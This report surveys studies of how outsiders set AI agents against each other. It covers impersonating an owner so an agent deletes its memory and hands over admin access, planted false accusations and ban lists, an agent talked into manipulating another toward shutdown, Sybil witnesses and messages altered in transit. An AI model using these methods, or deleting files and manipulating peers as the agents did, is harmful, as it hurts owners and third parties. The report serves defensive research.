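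*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes the smaller test. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents that they could reach by email and on the chat service Discord. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, where it could run almost any command, and files that kept its memory between conversations. Each could also rewrite its own instructions.

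Each agent had an owner, but other people and agents could also write to it. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, comes with security advice against giving untrusted people this kind of access, so the test shows what can go wrong in a badly protected network. People prompted most of what the agents did, and the agents rarely acted on their own even when told to. An agent that waits for instructions is unlikely to start a feud, so the test is better evidence about whether agents believe false claims than about whether they retaliate.

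### An impostor opens a new channel

Several researchers had tried and failed to pass as Ash's owner, Chris. Another researcher then changed their display name to "Chris", but Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher next opened a new private channel under the same name. There, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as Chris. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, took a new name and handed over administrative access.

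The impostor accused nobody, so this case covers only the false signal and the wrong belief. But an outsider who can pass as an agent's owner can order it to commit a hostile act, without having to persuade any agent that its counterpart is hostile. In the glove deal, the competing buyer could have posed as the first clinic's manager and told its agent to empty the store. The second clinic's agent would then have had accurate evidence of a hostile act.

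Storing the owner's permanent ID in Ash's instructions would have exposed the impostor in any Discord channel. On other platforms, the owner would need another proof of identity, such as a cryptographic signature.

### From accusation to punishment

Shapira repeated the impersonation on 19 February, after the two weeks ended. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that someone called Haman Harasha was trying to harm him and all Jews, and asked it to warn everyone it could. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked"; Haman is the villain of the biblical Book of Esther. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list and others, and within minutes several people asked Shapira about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but an unrelated suspension prevented it.

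A diagram in *Agents of Chaos* lists damage to Haman's reputation among the agents as a result. The evidence shows only that Ash spread the claim, not whether any agent that received the message believed the claim or would have acted on it.

In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for a Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a table of banned members, with false accusations of offences such as violence and privacy violations. When the researcher asked Ash to enforce the bans, Ash removed the members from the server, including Shapira. The accused were people rather than other agents.

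The researcher also used the constitution to turn Ash against other agents. The constitution declared an "Agents' Security Test Day", when Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and Ash sent Flux six manipulative emails. Ash refused the researcher's "holiday" instructions about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording them until it complied. The hostile messages Flux received really came from Ash, although an outsider had arranged them. This is the closest the test came to setting two agents against each other, but it did not require Ash to believe anything bad about Flux.

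A false accusation also arose without anyone planning it or forging anything. Shapira sent Ash a fictional password, then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its whole email program, though the email remained on the mail provider's server. Ash then described the episode on Moltbook. The next day, the researchers heard that another agent had responded to this account by putting Ash on its "arrests" list for deleting the password "without authorization, which constitutes credential theft", even though Shapira had asked for the deletion.

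### Warnings from other agents

Agents that share accusations can also share useful warnings. Shapira separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that Shapira was making the same series of requests to both of them to find out what they could access. Mira agreed and promised to refuse in future. The researchers found no record of this promise in Mira's memory files, so it might not have lasted.

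Mira could compare Doug's warning with its own record of the same requests, but the contacts who received Ash's message about Haman had nothing to compare it with. Agents that act on each other's warnings are therefore easier to exploit when they can't check them. The exchange between Doug and Mira gave the researchers the idea for the Haman test.

Doug and Mira also resisted an attempt to turn them against their own owner, Andy. A researcher posing as Andy emailed them, said an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and asked them to ignore the impostor. Both agents refused, then asked the Discord account whether it was still Andy. It said yes, but an impostor would have given the same answer. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as extra support, although both relied on the same account.

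When the researcher offered other proof of identity, such as a photograph, Doug replied that accepting it would mean "letting you define what counts as proof". This caution is sensible with an impostor, but an innocent agent that an outsider had framed and locked out of its account would get the same refusal when it tried to explain.

### A pile-on in a network of more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. A timer activated them every few minutes, so they could act without waiting for instructions. They could post on a forum, send private messages, pay each other and trade goods. They could also vote on each other's contributions, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. By the time of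 the test, the agents had been interacting for weeks.

The attacker, whom Microsoft Research calls Alice, wanted to damage the reputation of an agent called Charlie without leaving a trace. Alice manipulated another agent, Bob, into posting that Charlie was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and add made-up support. Other agents joined in, and some invented details, such as that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

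The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Bob wrote 108 of them, and the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each. Microsoft Research does not say how many comments supported the accusation, how many came from agents that Alice had nudged, or how long the pile-on lasted. The platform made agents wait 30 minutes between posts. If this limit also applied to comments, Bob's alone would have taken more than two days.

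Checking signatures would not have stopped this attack. Bob did write the post, so a signature would have confirmed its origin and made the accusation look more reliable. The person Bob represented had neither written nor approved it, and nothing in the thread pointed to Alice.

In another test, Alice told one agent to act as a new agent's "onboarding buddy" and report back on it. The agent turned this instruction into a friendly questionnaire in its own words, and Alice's role was invisible from then on. To find the source of a quarrel, an investigator would have to trace messages across the whole network, because neither quarrelling agent would have seen Alice's instruction.

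Malicious messages can also keep spreading without further action by the attacker. Alice sent one agent a message asking it to reveal private data and pass the instructions on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, returned to the first and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents ran out of permitted actions. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, later reported more than 100 agents, but the original account gives six.

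The agents developed some defences without instructions from the researchers. One agent began posting regular warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. The manifesto may be less useful against false accusations than against requests for private data. It spread the same way as the accusation against Charlie, through a popular post that other agents copied.

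### Three witnesses controlled by one attacker

A cautious agent might check an accusation with other agents before believing it. Microsoft Research tested how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker, Alice, registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each told the victim about the same invented audit in different words and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. If the victim checked with them, it would only be asking Alice's other agents. Using fake identities in this way is called a Sybil attack.

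Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had messaged privately, a summary of each conversation and the number of messages. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. Others refused, and one wrote that agreement among several accounts was not a credential.

Alice wanted private data, but the same method could support a false accusation. Suppose the first clinic's agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the second clinic is cheating, or odds of 1 to 9. Three suppliers say that it is, and each is four times as likely to say so if the accusation is true. The result depends on who they are:

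| Who is behind the three reports | Odds of cheating | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent suppliers | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| One honest source repeated three times | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| An attacker who would make the accusation anyway | 1 to 9 | 10% |

In the earlier example, Iran had to be 75 percent sure before it retaliated. Three independent reports would have been enough, but not one source repeated three times, because an agent can learn very little from the number of witnesses until it knows whether they are independent.

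An attacker may need to control only some of the witnesses. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Cui and Du in which a minority of agents, controlled by an attacker, joined a debate and used confident arguments to pull the others towards the attacker's chosen answer.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving each agent a reputation as a reporter. If *v* of an agent's reports have proved valid and *f* have proved false, its reputation is

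(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. One false report lowers it to 1/2, and the agent's next report can't trigger a check without support from others. An agent could still protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones, so under the proposal a false report also lowers reputation by more than a true one raises it.

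This would limit repeated lies from the same identity. In the pile-on, however, Bob would have been penalized for Alice's lie. Alice could also have registered new agents, each with a starting reputation of 2/3. The checks would still protect Charlie if they used the platform's own logs, but not if they relied on asking other agents.

### How the accused responded

None of these cases became a retaliation spiral:

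| Case | Did agents believe the claim? | What they did to the accused | Did the accused retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor poses as Ash's owner | Ash did | Nobody was accused | Does not apply |
| An email says an impostor controls Andy's accounts | No | Nothing | Does not apply |
| Accusation against Haman Harasha | Ash acted on it | Ash sent warnings about him | He did not exist |
| List of banned members | Ash acted on it | Ash removed them from the server | Not reported |
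| Instructions to shut down other agents | No accusation needed | Ash sent Flux manipulative emails | Not reported |
| Charge of credential theft against Ash | One agent did | It put Ash on its "arrests" list | Not reported |
| Accusation against Charlie | Some agents repeated it | They attacked Charlie's reputation | Not reported |
| The invented audit | Many agents did | Nobody was accused | Does not apply |

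An accused agent may also give in. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without asking them, and one of them, Alex, confronted Ash about it. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. Alex rejected each offer as too little, and Ash went on to delete the researchers' names from its memory files and agree to leave the server. It refused to show Alex the whole memory file, and it offered to erase the file but later refused. More than an hour later, its owner told it that it could stay, and it did. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the model's training to be helpful and to respond to distress made Ash easy to exploit.

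Ash had done something wrong in that case, but agents can also give in to false accusations. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage their own correct work when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. In its tests, the agent does not have access to the evidence that would disprove the accusation. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence.

An outsider could therefore end a partnership without provoking a fight. If the second clinic's agent responded to a false accusation by apologising and giving up its share of the gloves, it would lose out even though nobody had retaliated. But agents may be less submissive towards a rival agent than towards a person who seems upset. The coding agents in Anthropic's experiment sabotaged each other long before any of them apologised.

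### How much the two tests can show

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not try to measure how often failures happen. One success shows that an attack is possible, but the researchers often reworded a request until it worked and did not record every failed attempt. The study had only six named agents, so the results may also reflect how a few people set up their machines. Ash was the target in most of the cases relevant to provoked conflict.

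Microsoft Research studied a larger and more active network, but it reported only one pile-on and had no control group. Bob's post might have drawn many comments whatever it said, because Alice had other agents promote it. To separate the effect of the post's content from the effect of the promotion, the researchers could have promoted a harmless post about Charlie in the same way and compared the responses.

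Neither test gave the accused a strong reason to retaliate. Nobody reports that Charlie lost money, a deal or access to a tool. Charlie also couldn't have retaliated against Alice, because her role was hidden, and may not have had a useful way to retaliate against 42 agents. A conflict between two agents with a valuable deal at stake could go quite differently.

Newer models have replaced all the models in both tests, and no controlled replication of either test is known. Huang and colleagues provide some related evidence on later models from a simulated coffee market. Buyers sometimes persuaded GPT-5.1 to sell at a loss by making absurd claims, such as that a fictional treaty capped the price of beans. When GPT-5 traded against itself without such tactics, it made no losing deals in 1,000 rounds. The team says its forthcoming work finds a similar weakness in models up to GPT-5.4. These lies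 concerned prices and rules, so the results don't show whether the same models would believe an accusation against another agent.

### Incidents on public platforms

The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that it found access keys for about 1.5 million agents in an unprotected Moltbook database. Anyone with a key could post and send messages as the agent it belonged to, and the exposed keys included those of the best-known agents. Moltbook closed the last of the security gaps on 1 February 2026, about three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

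SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the keys before then. This is only mildly reassuring, because a message sent with a stolen key would look genuine. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* similarly says that such weaknesses leave it unclear who is behind an agent's posts.

Fake witnesses would have been easy to create as well. Only about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said he could register a million agents in minutes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people had got around Moltbook's checks to run large campaigns of spam and hidden instructions. A quarrel between two agents on the site might therefore be the work of one person.

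Moltbook's conversations were probably too short for a long spiral of retaliation, though. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from the site's first days, or about 2.5 comments per post. Conversations went no deeper than four replies, and only 4.1 percent of interactions were reciprocal. Many agents could still pile on to one post.

Fake identities have already distorted reputations on a system meant for business between agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reviews on blockchains such as Ethereum. Removing reviews that appeared to come from fake identities lowered the median score by 15.9 points among Ethereum agents that also had other reviews. The inflated scores were concentrated among agents that offered working services, which customers were most likely to choose. The suspicious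 reviews praised their targets, but an outsider could use the same method to accuse a competitor.

Public cases of hostile agents have mostly involved people as victims. In November 2026, the researcher Matias (2026) asked whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment, and linked to one person's account of an agent that had published a "hit piece" about them. The third party that interferes may also be an AI system. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reports that a UK government agency found that models from two leading companies had adopted false identities on their own. There is no known public case of a forged accusation making two agents retaliate against each other, but because identities are so easy to fake, investigators might mistake such a case for an ordinary dispute.

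## Tests of whether AI agents notice a lying third party

Unlike the two live tests, controlled experiments can measure how often agents fall for a lie, because the researchers choose the lie in advance and count the responses. In most of these experiments the liar speaks in its own name, so they measure whether an agent stops relying on a source that has misled it. The experiments provide little evidence about messages forged in an innocent agent's name, and almost none about retaliation.

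### One liar among four sources

Anthropic ran the most direct test in its August 2026 study. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting part of the truth. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

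As the liar lied more often, the share of correct route choices held near 85 percent for Mythos 5 but fell to 62 percent for the Sonnet models. Newer models generally did better, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios. The scores measure only the listener's decisions, so a listener could score well by identifying the liar or just by giving odd reports less weight.

This test was easier than many real cases because the reports overlapped. In the glove deal, the first clinic's agent had only one message about the reservation and nothing to check it against. The test also used a different kind of lie, because the scout misreported routes, whereas an outsider who wants to start a fight has to misreport what another agent did.

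### Keeping score of who lies

An agent can keep track of its sources with a reputation score. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed one that takes two counts. If *r* of a source's reports have proved true and *s* have proved false, its score is

(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

The score is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible rate of truth-telling is. The curve starts flat, which gives a new source a score of 1/2, and narrows as evidence comes in. One true report raises the score to 2/3. After ten reports, a source scores 9/12, or 0.75, if the agent has caught it lying twice, and 11/12, or 0.92, if all ten were true.

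This formula gives the same score whatever order the reports come in, but a source's honesty can change. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply both counts by a forgetting factor before adding each new report. With a factor of 0.9, the source with two lies in ten scores 0.79 if the lies came first and 0.66 if they came last.

Suppose the first clinic's agent again puts the odds that the second clinic is cheating at 1 to 9, and treats a source's score as the chance that any report from that source is true. An accusation from a source with a score of 0.75 then triples the odds to 3 to 9, a 25 percent chance, which is too low to justify emptying the store.

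A liar can do better by first building a record of honesty. After 27 true reports about small matters, its score is 28/29, and one false accusation then raises the probability of cheating to 28/37, or 76 percent. That would have been enough for Iran to retaliate in the earlier example. Jøsang and Ismail describe a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built by praising each other and making honest sales. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports a related weakness in language models trained to judge their peers by past performance, whose accuracy fell when the track record favored the wrong peer.

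The forgetting factor limits this trick. With a factor of 0.9, the count of true reports can never exceed 10, so no score can rise above 11/12 and no single accusation can raise the clinic's estimate above 55 percent. But the agent also forgets old lies. Jøsang and Ismail suggest another protection, giving more weight to feedback from valuable transactions.

The system assumes that agents can't change identity and that a separate mechanism confirms who sent each report. Without that mechanism, forging two of an honest source's ten reports gives that source a score of 0.75 without damaging the outsider's own record.

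### Seeing a betrayal and cooperating anyway

Identifying a liar helps only if the agent then acts differently. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested this with a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation benefits the players only if everyone takes part. Engineers call a participant "Byzantine" if it may send false messages, and "cheap talk" means messages that don't directly affect payoffs or bind the sender.

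Four agents, each running on a different model, played five rounds. In each round they broadcast one word and then chose stag or hare. If all four chose stag, each earned 10 points. Otherwise those who chose hare earned 3 and those who chose stag earned nothing. In some trials a scripted player always broadcast "stag" and chose hare. In others it chose hare only half the time. This is how often the remaining players chose stag, over 20 trials of each kind:

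| Betrayer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Always chooses hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Chooses hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

From the second round on, the agents mentioned the betrayal in their written reasoning. El Mir and colleagues report that about half the agents still cooperated, but that average includes the first round, before any agent had seen a betrayal. In later rounds, between 27 and 43 percent cooperated.

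The response depended on the model. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 switched permanently to hare in every trial, while Qwen2.5 did so in 2 of 15 and Llama 3.3 in 3 of 13. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 earned 2.42 points a round, compared with 0.45 for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3. After four failed rounds, one Qwen agent reasoned that the repeated cooperative words might be a sign of growing trust. Forgiving a player who defected by mistake can restore cooperation, but it could not do so here because the betrayer was never going to cooperate.

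The steady betrayer cut the others' average score from 8.0 points a round to 1.5, and they had no way to exclude it. The erratic betrayer earned 2.64 points a round, 11 percent more than its victims' 2.37, but the margins of error were about 0.8 and 0.7 points, so the gap may be due to chance. The erratic betrayer's advantage is that the others keep hoping it will cooperate, but it would have earned more, a guaranteed 3 points a round, by choosing hare every time.

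### Knowing who the saboteur is

In the repeated negotiations that Sarker and colleagues studied in October 2026, honest agents could succeed without the saboteur, which was not possible in the stag hunt. Five parties, one of which secretly wanted no deal, negotiated over five issues with four options each. A deal passed if four of the five accepted it, and every game had a package that met the minimum demands of all four honest parties. The same parties played 20 games, and honest agents that kept trust scores carried only those scores from one game to the next.

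By the fifth game of the main experiment, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments. These accurate scores led to more deals only with guidance. To find out why, the researchers reran the games with the same scores and added advice on how to use them. The table shows how often agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal when one of the honest parties was a hard bargainer. Without any scores, they reached one in 45.5 percent of games.

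| How agents scored each other | Scores only | Same scores plus advice |
|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Fixed list of five measures | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Agent's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

Sarker and colleagues call the scores' unused value the "trust–agreement gap". The same advice with random scores raised the rate only to 55.5 percent, an increase that could be due to chance, so the agents needed to know who the saboteur was.

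Many of the deals that failed did so by one vote. An honest party holding out for better terms rejected a good deal along with the saboteur, and the two rejections blocked it. The honest party recognised that its own vote was decisive in only 0.8 percent of such cases. Some agents reasoned that the saboteur's opposition had already blocked the deal, although a deal could pass with one rejection. A saboteur could therefore still block agreement after everyone had identified it.

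Some of the suspicion also fell on honest parties. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used the fixed list of measures, at most 30 percent of its votes on proposals from distrusted parties were on the saboteur's. Most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers, who, like the saboteur, reject many offers. A firm negotiator would therefore be easy to blame for a saboteur's actions, as an aggressive state is.

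Not all models showed this gap. Advice made little difference to Gemini in most conditions, although Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok did. The saboteur had little effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash because it reached a deal in 94.5 percent of games without trust scores, and it almost never accepted less than its minimum to get one.

### A hidden member who stalls a group

In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a saboteur with an even simpler aim, to keep other agents apart. Three honest agents running on GPT-4o started at random points on a line numbered 0 to 20 and had ten rounds to gather at one point, with no reason to prefer any point over another. The fourth agent was either also honest or an insider who pretended to cooperate while trying to stop them from gathering.

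The honest agents agreed in 95 percent of runs without an insider. They agreed in 86 percent when the insider was a language model told to obstruct, and in 83 percent when it was a program the researchers had trained for the task. With 500 runs of each kind, the insiders' effect is clear, but the difference between the two insiders could be due to chance.

The effect also varied with the make-up of the group. The researchers had told some honest agents to be stubborn and others to be suggestible or neutral. In groups with two stubborn agents and a neutral one, agreement rose from 82 percent without an insider to 92 and 96 percent with one. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether the honest agents noticed the insider. The experiment does show that an insider can assess its targets quickly, because a classifier identified every agent's assigned personality from a single observed game.

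Groups of agents can also stall without sabotage. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) reports that language-model agents often failed to agree on a number even when none of them was hostile and none cared which number they chose. So an investigator who finds a deadlocked group can't assume that someone sabotaged it.

A group can sometimes limit the damage without identifying the liar. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tested a filter that ignores the most extreme proposals before each agent updates its own. When every agent could hear every other, the filter produced agreement where prompted agents had failed to reach it. In theory, agreement is possible as long as fewer than a third of the agents are hostile. But the filter works on numbers, so it can't be applied to accusations. It also ignores an honest agent whose information differs from everyone else's.

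### What more suspicion costs

Anthropic tested for the opposite failure, which is ignoring someone who is right. In a "hidden profile" task, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice, and facts known only to individual members would reveal the right one. *Consilience* (2026) traces the design to a 1985 study of human groups by Stasser and Titus. In Anthropic's version, four agents discussed a decision such as whom to hire and then voted between two options.

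Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85 percent of 400 runs. Groups running on the other models did so in 17 to 36 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Distrust may not be the only cause of the low scores, since people in similar groups often don't mention what only they know, or drop it once the others seem to agree.

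An honest warning can look like a lie, because both may come from one source that disagrees with the rest. An agent that drops any source contradicted by two others will catch the lying scout, but it will also ignore a lone honest witness contradicted by two colluding sources. The beta reputation system has a similar problem when agents weigh each report by the reporter's record. An accusation from a source with eight true reports and two false ones counts for 0.57 of a full report, and one from a newcomer gets no weight. Fake witnesses therefore have no influence until they build up a record, but the first honest agent to notice a forgery may also be a newcomer, and its warning would get no weight either.

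Anthropic concludes that simply making agents more or less suspicious will fix one failure and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so an agent can get better at distinguishing lies from warnings without becoming more suspicious overall.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measure these two qualities separately. They had simulated users challenge models' answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. If *H* is how often a model gives way to a user who is right and *F* is how often it gives way to one who is wrong, its ability to tell them apart is

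*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose an agent accepts 84 percent of true warnings and 16 percent of false ones, which makes *d*′ about 2. A caution to be careful might cut these rates to 50 and 2.3 percent. The agent now believes far fewer lies, but *d*′ is still 2 and it misses half of the true warnings.

Basta and colleagues instructed three models to change an answer only if the evidence held up. Without the instruction, when users claimed authority, Llama 3.3 gave way to wrong users in 97 percent of conversations and to right users in 99 percent. With it, those rates fell to 11 and 38 percent. GPT-6 Luna also gave way less often, but its *d*′, a measure of how well it distinguished right users from wrong ones, did not improve. Llama's *d*′ improved for some kinds of pressure, partly because it had started with so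 much room to improve.

In tests where users disputed facts with seven models, forceful wording had little effect. Citing a textbook that the model couldn't consult made five of them more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. A forged accusation might gain credibility in the same way by citing a log that the victim can't open, although these tests didn't involve agents accusing each other.

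### When distrust is what the outsider wants

A competitor may be able to stop two agents from dealing with each other by making them doubt everything they hear, even if neither believes a particular lie. El Mir and colleagues produced this effect without any betrayer by changing who could see whose messages. All four agents chose stag in only 5 percent of rounds when they knew that they could hear only their two neighbours, but in every round when the same limit applied and nobody mentioned it.

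The comparison is imperfect because the version that didn't mention the limit also left out the number of players, and this wording raised cooperation from 70 to 100 percent even when nothing was hidden. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that an outsider could disrupt a group by truthfully telling it that some of its messages are private.

Suspicion can also spread from one agent to the rest. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, put teams of four in an escape game where checking a teammate's work cost a coin, and a wrong answer or too long a wait could be fatal. After one teammate made a mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at that teammate. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rechecked everyone, including teammates who had made no mistakes. If agents react as the Claude models did, an outsider who framed one of them could weaken trust in the whole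 team.

The timing of the mistakes mattered more than their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 percent of its checks at the culprit after two mistakes in a row, but only 24 percent after two mistakes far apart, which is about what an even split would give. An outsider limited to two forgeries would therefore do best to make them back to back, as it would against tit-for-tat players.

Constant checking did not keep the agents safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked nearly six times a game even when its teammate was always right. The model that never learned to trust earned the least in every scenario with mistakes, and 99 percent of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision.

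Some newer models still pay for tests they don't need. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 32 scenarios in which testing a partner cost more than it was worth. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. More than half of all the needless tests could not have helped even if they had been free. GPT-5.6 Sol was close to perfect across the whole benchmark. The scenarios contained no liar, but an outsider who raised doubts about a partner might lead the other models to spend even more on tests.

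Checking an accusation against one's own records has fewer drawbacks than distrusting everyone. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents posted public comments on how others had treated them, and the group gradually shunned persistent defectors. Cooperation survived even when gossipers colluded, because agents could compare the gossip with their own experience. For example, an agent that reads a false complaint about itself knows that the author is lying. But other readers, like those who joined the pile-on against Charlie, may have nothing to compare the complaint with.

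Basta and colleagues' second experiment gave the agents better evidence to check. A customer-support agent was allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed verification. Users with and without valid verification applied the same kinds of pressure. In 960 conversations per model without valid verification, five of the seven models never changed the address or claimed to have changed it. The same five carried out at least 98 percent of the verified requests. One of them was Llama 3.3, which had abandoned correct answers almost every time a user pushed.

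## Agent-to-agent protocols and what they can verify

The customer-support agents in Basta and colleagues' test could rely on the system to report whether a user had passed verification. Agents from different companies similarly need a way to check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. In two experiments from 2025, agents had no such check, and an outsider who could only interfere with their messages usually got the intended result.

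### Altering messages in transit

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an "agent-in-the-middle" attack. A team of agents running on GPT-4o answered science questions or wrote short programs while an attacker intercepted every message to one of them. The attacker controlled none of the agents and knew nothing about the team's structure. The attacker's own language model read the intercepted messages, evaluated how well its last attempt had worked and sent the victim new instructions.

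In some tests the attacker tried to make the team produce a particular bad output, such as a program with an extra function that scanned the names of the user's files. This worked in 40.7 to 98.5 percent of cases, depending on the task and on how the agents passed messages to each other. In other tests the attacker tried to make the team refuse the task, which worked in 63.8 to 99.3 percent of cases.

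The attacker's success rate was at least 73 percent when adding its function to a program, but fell as low as 41 percent when changing answers to science questions. He and colleagues think the other agents noticed wrong answers more easily because a program with an extra function still did its job. A false statement about a partner might also go unnoticed, since it need not conflict with the recipient's work.

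Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, made the tampering harder to spot. They trained a model to spread an attack over several rounds and to keep each altered message close to the original in meaning and wording. Another language model, the guard, inspected every message. The attack succeeded in 71.8 to 95.3 percent of cases. Its stealth scores, which are higher when the guard catches less, ranged from 67.5 to 82.6, compared with 12.1 to 48.5 for He and colleagues' attacks in the same tests. The success rates may overstate how well the method works, because the attacking model chose its own goal for each task.

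Both experiments showed that agents act on a false signal, but measured only corrupted tasks, not retaliation. The agents were on the same team, so they had no reason to fight, and the attackers were not trying to provoke conflict between them.

Looking for suspicious wording seems to be a weak defence. "We will take half of the delivery" and "We will take all of the delivery" differ by one word, and either could be genuine. With a digital signature, the recipient doesn't have to judge which is more plausible. The sender computes the signature from the message with a private key, and the recipient checks it with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone changes even one character of the message.

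### How Agent2Agent works

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for communication between agents from different makers. Its developers froze version 1.0 in March 2026, and in August A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced that the project was joining the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Adoption is still limited. In November, Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) counted 5 of 22 AI firms as users.

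In A2A, the agent that makes a request is the client and the agent that answers it is the server. According to A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an exchange goes like this:

1. **Discovery.** The client fetches the server's agent card, a file that lists the agent's name, skills, web addresses and accepted login methods. The card usually sits at a standard address on the server's website, but the client can also get it from a catalogue.
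2. **Authentication.** The client obtains credentials by some route outside the protocol and attaches them to every request.
3. **Message.** The client sends a message containing text, files or structured data. The server either replies directly or opens a task.
4. **Task.** The task has its own ID and moves through states such as "working", "completed" and "rejected". The client can ask for updates, keep a connection open to receive them, or have the server send notifications.

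The first clinic's agent could use this exchange to ask the second clinic's agent to place the joint glove order, and it would learn whether the task had succeeded. It couldn't use the protocol to inspect the other agent's intentions, because A2A is designed to let agents work together without seeing each other's reasoning, plans or tools. This design protects trade secrets.

### Required and optional checks

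The specification distinguishes between what an agent must do, should do and may do. These are the rules that matter most for an outsider who wants to set two agents against each other:

| Check | Status in A2A 1.0 | What an outsider could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt connections between live agents | Required | Read or change messages on the network |
| Server authenticates every request | Required | Send requests in another agent's name |
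| Client checks the server's certificate | Recommended | Pose as the server |
| Provider signs the agent card | Optional | Alter the card, or publish a fake one |
| Client verifies a card's signature before trusting it | Recommended | Get a fake card accepted |
| Server detects repeated messages | Optional | Send a genuine message again |
| Server keeps every message in the task's history | Optional | Exploit gaps in the record |
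| Sender signs each message | Not specified | Alter a message that passes through a third agent |

Two agents can follow every mandatory rule in the A2A Protocol specification and still rely on unsigned agent cards. The specification's April 2026 text is also inconsistent about notifications. One section requires clients to confirm that a notification is authentic, but another only recommends that they verify its source.

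Encryption with a checked certificate would stop an attacker who could only reach the network between two agents. But the protection ends at each machine, so a third agent that relays the message can change the text before passing it on through another encrypted connection. Encryption also leaves neither side with evidence it can show to anyone else, because once the connection closes, each agent has only its own log, which it could have edited.

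A signature on the message itself would solve both problems, because it stays valid wherever the message goes and only the sender's key could have produced it. A2A defines a signature format for cards but not for messages, although two agents could add one through its extension system.

A2A requires a server to stream updates in order, but a client that disconnects may miss some of them. According to the specification, messages "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". An agent that treats a missing reply as a sign of bad faith is therefore assuming reliable delivery, which A2A does not guarantee.

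### Copied cards and stolen credentials

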